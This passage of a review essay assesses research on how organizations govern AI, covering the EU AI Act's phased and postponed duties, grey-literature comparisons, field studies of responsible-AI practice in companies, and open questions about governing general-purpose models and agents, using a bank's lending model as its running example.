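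Data protection units, which have that legal backing, could veto projects, but this caused problems. Officials often described relations between project teams and compliance units as adversarial, and some reduced a project's scope before showing it to the unit. Officials said projects went more smoothly where experts from both sides worked together in steering groups. If the bank gave its oversight unit a veto, it might therefore also want the unit's staff to join projects early, even though this would make them less independent.

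### Collaborative governance

Birkstedt and colleagues argue that research needs the organization as its common unit of analysis, but they also recommend looking beyond it to collaborative governance. This means identifying everyone inside and outside the organization who has a part in an AI system, clarifying what each is responsible for during the system's life, and studying them as a network. They suggest borrowing methods from the governance of the internet and nanotechnology.

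The reason is that organizations seldom build AI entirely by themselves. If the bank bought its lending model from a vendor, its oversight unit could learn how the model was trained only from the vendor. The authors accept that their approach would require organizations to be more open about their AI.

They say much less about what should happen when the parties disagree. The vendor may want to keep its methods secret, while the bank wants a quick launch and refused applicants want reasons. Listing responsibilities doesn't settle who has to give way, and the large technology companies that hold much of the expertise and power have little incentive to give way themselves.

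EU law will settle a small part of this. The AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), will require the provider of a high-risk AI system and most of its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will give. But the EU has postponed this requirement, along with most of the other rules on high-risk systems.

### The EU AI Act as a test

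The review suggests testing how well an organization's governance holds up when its surroundings change, with the AI Act, then only a proposal, as an example. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. For organizations that use AI, which the Act calls deployers, the position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Duty | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Avoid banned uses, such as social scoring and, in most cases, emotion recognition at work | Applies since February 2025, with new bans on generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026 |
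| Support AI literacy among staff | Applies since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Tell people about certain uses, such as deepfakes | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Follow the rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Follow the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

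The change to AI literacy is relevant to the review's call for staff training. Organizations used to have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. The bank still has to take steps to train its loan officers, but it doesn't have to guarantee that any of them reaches a particular level.

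The postponement affects the bank more. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. From December 2027 the bank will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. These duties come closer than the review to specifying what power overseers need, although the Act doesn't require an AI oversight unit.

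The EU postponed these rules largely because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the harmonised standards by October 2026.

Many older systems will still fall outside the test in December 2027, because a type of high-risk system already on the market before the rules start to apply can generally stay exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep an old lending model partly to avoid the new duties, which would be worth studying.

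Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only delayed the rules. The delay gives researchers about a year to record how banks govern their lending models before the high-risk rules apply. They could repeat the study afterwards to see what changed.

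## Has later research filled the gaps?

Later research has only partly filled the gaps. More empirical studies now exist, and a few researchers have observed how companies govern AI from the inside. Their studies help with the gaps about implementation, context and processes, but offer much less evidence on whether governance improves AI systems for the people affected by them.

### The Turku group's own studies

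A 2021 interview study by Seppälä, Birkstedt and Mäntymäki, which is missing from the review's sample, covered 13 organizations. According to Birkstedt's dissertation, the researchers identified four practices these organizations used to translate ethical principles into daily work. The study shows that the implementation gap was a little smaller than the review suggested, but it is too early to be evidence that the gap has narrowed since. Birkstedt also describes the 13 organizations as frontrunners, so the interviews can show what organizations are able to do but not what ordinary ones do.

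The dissertation's last article does more for the gap about context. It concerns organizations that provide AI-assisted services in high-risk domains, and Birkstedt reports seven factors that shape how they govern AI:

- the number of AI systems
- the industry sector
- regulation
- customer expectations
- culture and values
- strategic priorities
- the maturity of technology and processes

Birkstedt also distinguishes four approaches, labelled differentiating, pragmatic, risk-taking and disinterested.

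The factors may explain why two organizations under the same law might govern AI differently. A large bank with hundreds of models may need a permanent team, while a small lender with one purchased model might manage with a yearly review. But several factors overlap. Regulation depends heavily on the sector, for instance, so separating the effects of the two would take a large sample. The four labels describe how organizations approach governance, so a "disinterested" lender doesn't necessarily treat its applicants worse than a "pragmatic" one.

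### What practice documents add

The 2023 review covered only academic papers. Three of its authors and two colleagues later studied grey literature as well, meaning documents that organizations publish outside academic journals. *Implementing AI Governance* (Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2026) compares 48 academic studies with 27 documents from consultancies, standards bodies, AI developers and others.

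They found that academics tend to start from principles and concentrate on controls before a system goes into use, while the practice documents put more weight on policies and on what happens afterwards. For a bank's lending model, an academic paper would more likely describe testing the training data for bias, or a "quality gate" that the model must pass before launch. A practice document would more likely cover who may access the model, how to monitor it and what to do after an incident. Some academics do study monitoring, however, and some practice documents discuss how to stop attackers from corrupting training data.

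Khan and colleagues conclude that the two literatures depend on each other, and suggest that many organizations may be governing only one half of a system's life. Their evidence doesn't establish the second point, because they compared documents and didn't study organizations' practices. A consultancy's guide shows what the consultancy recommends, but not whether its clients follow the advice. A different selection of documents might also have shown a different emphasis. The researchers asked experts which publishers to look at, listed 26 organizations, found 292 documents and kept 27, excluding any that were purely technical or purely legal.

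Even so, some of the practical instructions on AI governance processes that Birkstedt and colleagues could not find in journals exist elsewhere. A bank could find advice on monitoring its lending model, for example, although it would have little evidence that the advice works.

### Can 48 be compared with three?

The 2023 review counted three empirical studies. The 2026 paper by Khan and colleagues has 48, but they set out to include only empirical studies, so their total can't show what share of the literature is empirical.

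They also searched different sources, looking for "AI governance" in 11 leading information systems journals and the proceedings of the field's main international and European conferences, neither of which appears in the 2023 sample. The search returned 1,501 results, of which 38 met the criteria, and citation chaining added ten more.

The word "empirical" also seems to have changed meaning. A table of governance practices in the 2026 paper lists ten academic sources. One of them, Shneiderman's *Bridging the gap between ethics and practice* (2020), is also in the 2023 sample. Birkstedt and colleagues give only totals for each type of paper, but they probably counted this one among their 61 conceptual papers. Its subtitle mentions guidelines, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, describe it as proposing a three-layer governance structure with recommendations.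 Another of the ten sources is a literature review, which Birkstedt and colleagues counted as a separate type.

Either the 2023 reviewers would not have called some of the 48 papers empirical, or Khan and colleagues drew on papers outside the 48. Four of the ten sources also appeared before the search period began in January 2022, though citation chaining could explain that.

Even some of the clearly empirical papers are not about organizations governing AI. Judging by their titles, one paper that Khan and colleagues cite compares how people perceive rejection messages from AI and from human resources staff, and another tests whether ChatGPT's forecasts are too optimistic. Such results could help a company design AI controls, but they don't show how any company runs those controls.

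*Responsible AI Governance* is a better comparison because it included both kinds of paper. It classed 19 of its 61 studies (31%) as empirical, against about 4% in the 2023 review. Its search ran to 2023, and 27 of the 61 studies appeared in that year, so part of the difference is probably real growth in empirical research. But its search terms also left out "ethics", and the totals can't separate the effect of that choice from the growth.

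Batool, Zowghi and Bano analyzed only 28 articles in a later version of their review, so the 31% share may not hold for that smaller set. Birkstedt and colleagues were probably right to expect more empirical work, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

### What do other reviewers conclude?

The 61 studies in the earlier version also allow a rough check on the gap about processes. *Responsible AI Governance* asked of each study who governs, what they govern, at which stage of development and by what means. Researchers had plenty of frameworks by 2023, but only 11 of the studies said who should govern, and only one dealt with governing the processes of development and deployment. Five studies answered all four questions, and two of those were empirical.

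Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy (2025), in *Responsible artificial intelligence governance*, offer a clearer way to sort the practices themselves:

- **Structural practices** settle who has which role and who may decide. The bank might give a committee the authority to withdraw a lending model.
- **Procedural practices** settle how the work gets done, such as which tests a model must pass before launch.
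- **Relational practices** help people work together and share knowledge, for example through regular meetings between data scientists and loan officers.

These categories come from earlier research on information governance. Decision rights, which the Turku definition leaves out, clearly fit in the structural category. The three authors still say that understanding of how to put principles into practice is limited.

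Ribeiro and colleagues likewise call for empirical validation of governance practices and for ways to measure their effectiveness. The nine reviews they cover do not include the 2023 review, which appeared in a journal outside the two digital libraries they searched, so their conclusion does not simply repeat the Turku group's. The support it provides is fairly weak, though, because only one person screened the papers and some of the nine reviews are about text-to-image models and recommendation systems.

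On the public sector, *Responsible implementation of AI in Government* (Peters, 2026) reviews 24 articles and also describes the implementation of responsible AI as insufficiently understood. Such statements are weaker evidence than the count of five complete answers in 61 studies, because people who write reviews usually justify them by saying that little is known.

### What happens inside companies?

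In *Toward AI Governance* (2022), Papagiannidis, Enholm and colleagues studied how three Norwegian energy companies, with between 100 and 530 employees, collected data, developed AI applications and handled the risks of using them in decisions. They had published a study of a single company the year before. For this one, they interviewed 15 people, including developers, analysts and heads of department, and checked their accounts against reports and internal documents.

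The study gives the kind of detail that the 2023 review found missing, but it was not designed to explain differences in context. The researchers chose three companies in the same country and industry, with AI teams of similar size and experience. This makes the companies easier to compare but leaves open whether a bank or a hospital would need the same practices.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied what happens when developers don't want to take part in responsible AI (RAI) work. In 2023 they worked with one technology organization where a governance team had prepared templates, workflows and training. They sat in on meetings and working sessions for about 22 hours and held five formal interviews, two with governance team members and three with data scientists.

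The governance work had little effect. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessment templates after the fact, solely to demonstrate compliance to clients. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings the governance team was invited to. One data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

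The study covered one organization, and the researchers could take notes but not record. Still, it suggests that the gap the review identified about processes involves two problems. An organization may lack a workable procedure, or its staff may see no reason to follow the one it has. More detailed templates would help only with the first problem.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied a similar problem at a startup where Jarvers was the AI governance officer, which gave them unusual access. The startup had about ten people in development and related roles. It was already certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but that certificate covers the organization's processes. Many of the AI Act's requirements apply to each system separately, so a bank could hold the same certificate without its developers knowing what the lending model has to log.

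The researchers extracted 14 requirements from the Act and took them to the development team in a workshop. The developers worked in three groups, wrote down what they already did, suggested ways to meet each requirement and ranked the suggestions by impact and effort. Some requirements matched what they wanted to do anyway, and their existing work already met others. They regarded the rest as administrative overhead, particularly those meant to let somebody verify the system.

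The company's products were not high-risk under the Act, so the team was preparing voluntarily and had less at stake than a bank with a credit model. Employees may also soften their criticism when the governance officer is present, although an outside researcher helped run the workshop. They still called some requirements box-ticking, which makes this part of the result more credible.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos also question the idea of a gap between principles and practice, which was the 2023 review's starting point. They cite fieldwork by Ruster and Davis in three AI startups, where principles and practices kept changing together. The bank's developers, for example, might revise their idea of fairness after seeing the first test results. If this is typical, an organization can't close the gap permanently.

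### Do the practices change outcomes?

For governance to benefit loan applicants, several things have to happen in turn. The bank must adopt a practice, its staff must take it seriously, the model or the way the bank uses it must change, and the change must make decisions better. The three field studies provide evidence about different steps:

| Study | Closest evidence to an outcome | What remains unknown |
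| --- | --- | --- |
| Papagiannidis and colleagues (2022) | Business benefits that the researchers draw from interviews and company documents | Whether governance caused them |
| Nahar and colleagues | Time spent looking for harms, and the range of harms found | Whether anyone changed a system |
| Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos | Follow-up on how the company implemented three requirements | Whether users were better off |

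The benefits in the Norwegian study include lower maintenance costs, more confidence in results and an advantage over competitors. However, Papagiannidis and colleagues attribute these to AI itself, so the study can't show what governance added. These are also benefits to the company, and none of the 15 interviewees was a customer.

The only experiment among the three came after the observations at the technology organization. Nahar and colleagues suspected that developers had heard so much about racial and gender bias that they no longer saw how responsible AI applied to their own projects. They therefore used a language model to write short stories in which each participant's own system caused unexpected harm. In one story, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessibility elevator because hardly anyone uses it, until the one disabled employee who depends on it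 is trapped inside.

They tested these stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to responsible AI. Those who saw the surprising stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. This shows that developers' indifference can change, at least briefly. But the participants had no client waiting for their work, and a longer list of harms is only useful if someone acts on it. The researchers say that observing a lasting change of attitude could take years.

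Better studies of outcomes would also need a carefully chosen measure. A bank that starts monitoring its lending model will probably record more errors than one that doesn't monitor it, so counting reported errors would make the better-governed bank look worse. Researchers would need to check a sample of lending decisions, including refusals, in the same way at both banks. That is expensive and requires access that few companies grant.

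Mittelstadt presents evidence that codes of ethics do little unless organizations enforce them, so adopting a practice may not lead to the later steps.

### What could a sample ending in 2021 not cover?

The search for the 2023 review stopped at papers from 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, so the review could not cover how organizations govern the general-purpose models that many of their employees now use.

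A lending model is built for one purpose, so the bank can test how well it serves that purpose. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, summarize a customer's file or answer questions about a mortgage, often for employees who have never worked with a data scientist. This complicates Kroll's argument that people can examine how somebody judged a system fit for its purpose, because the supplier can't foresee every purpose and an employee may invent a new one without asking anybody.

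Some of the practice documents that Khan and colleagues reviewed cover such models and recommend measures such as writing careful instructions for the model, training it further to behave safely and setting up guardrails against unacceptable uses. A bank that buys access to a model can usually write the instructions itself, but it depends largely on the supplier for further safety training. This dependence has made the review's call to study suppliers and customers together more relevant.

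AI agents raise a different problem because they carry out tasks in several steps and use other software. An agent at the bank might request missing documents, correct a customer's record and send the refusal. A loan officer who checked only the refusal would miss an error in the record. The bank would also have to decide which records the agent may change, which actions need approval first and who can stop it partway through a task.

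Research on governing agents has begun. Khan and colleagues cite a framework that Khoo, Foo and Lee proposed in 2025, and Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner's German interviews were about agents in public agencies. But the more detailed company studies are older than their publication dates suggest. The Norwegian one appeared in April 2022, and Nahar and colleagues made their observations in 2023. The indifference they saw among data scientists could easily recur with agents. Their remedy may work less well for agents, because it requires a developer to assess a system before release, and an employee in the mortgage department may be able to set up an agent without a developer.
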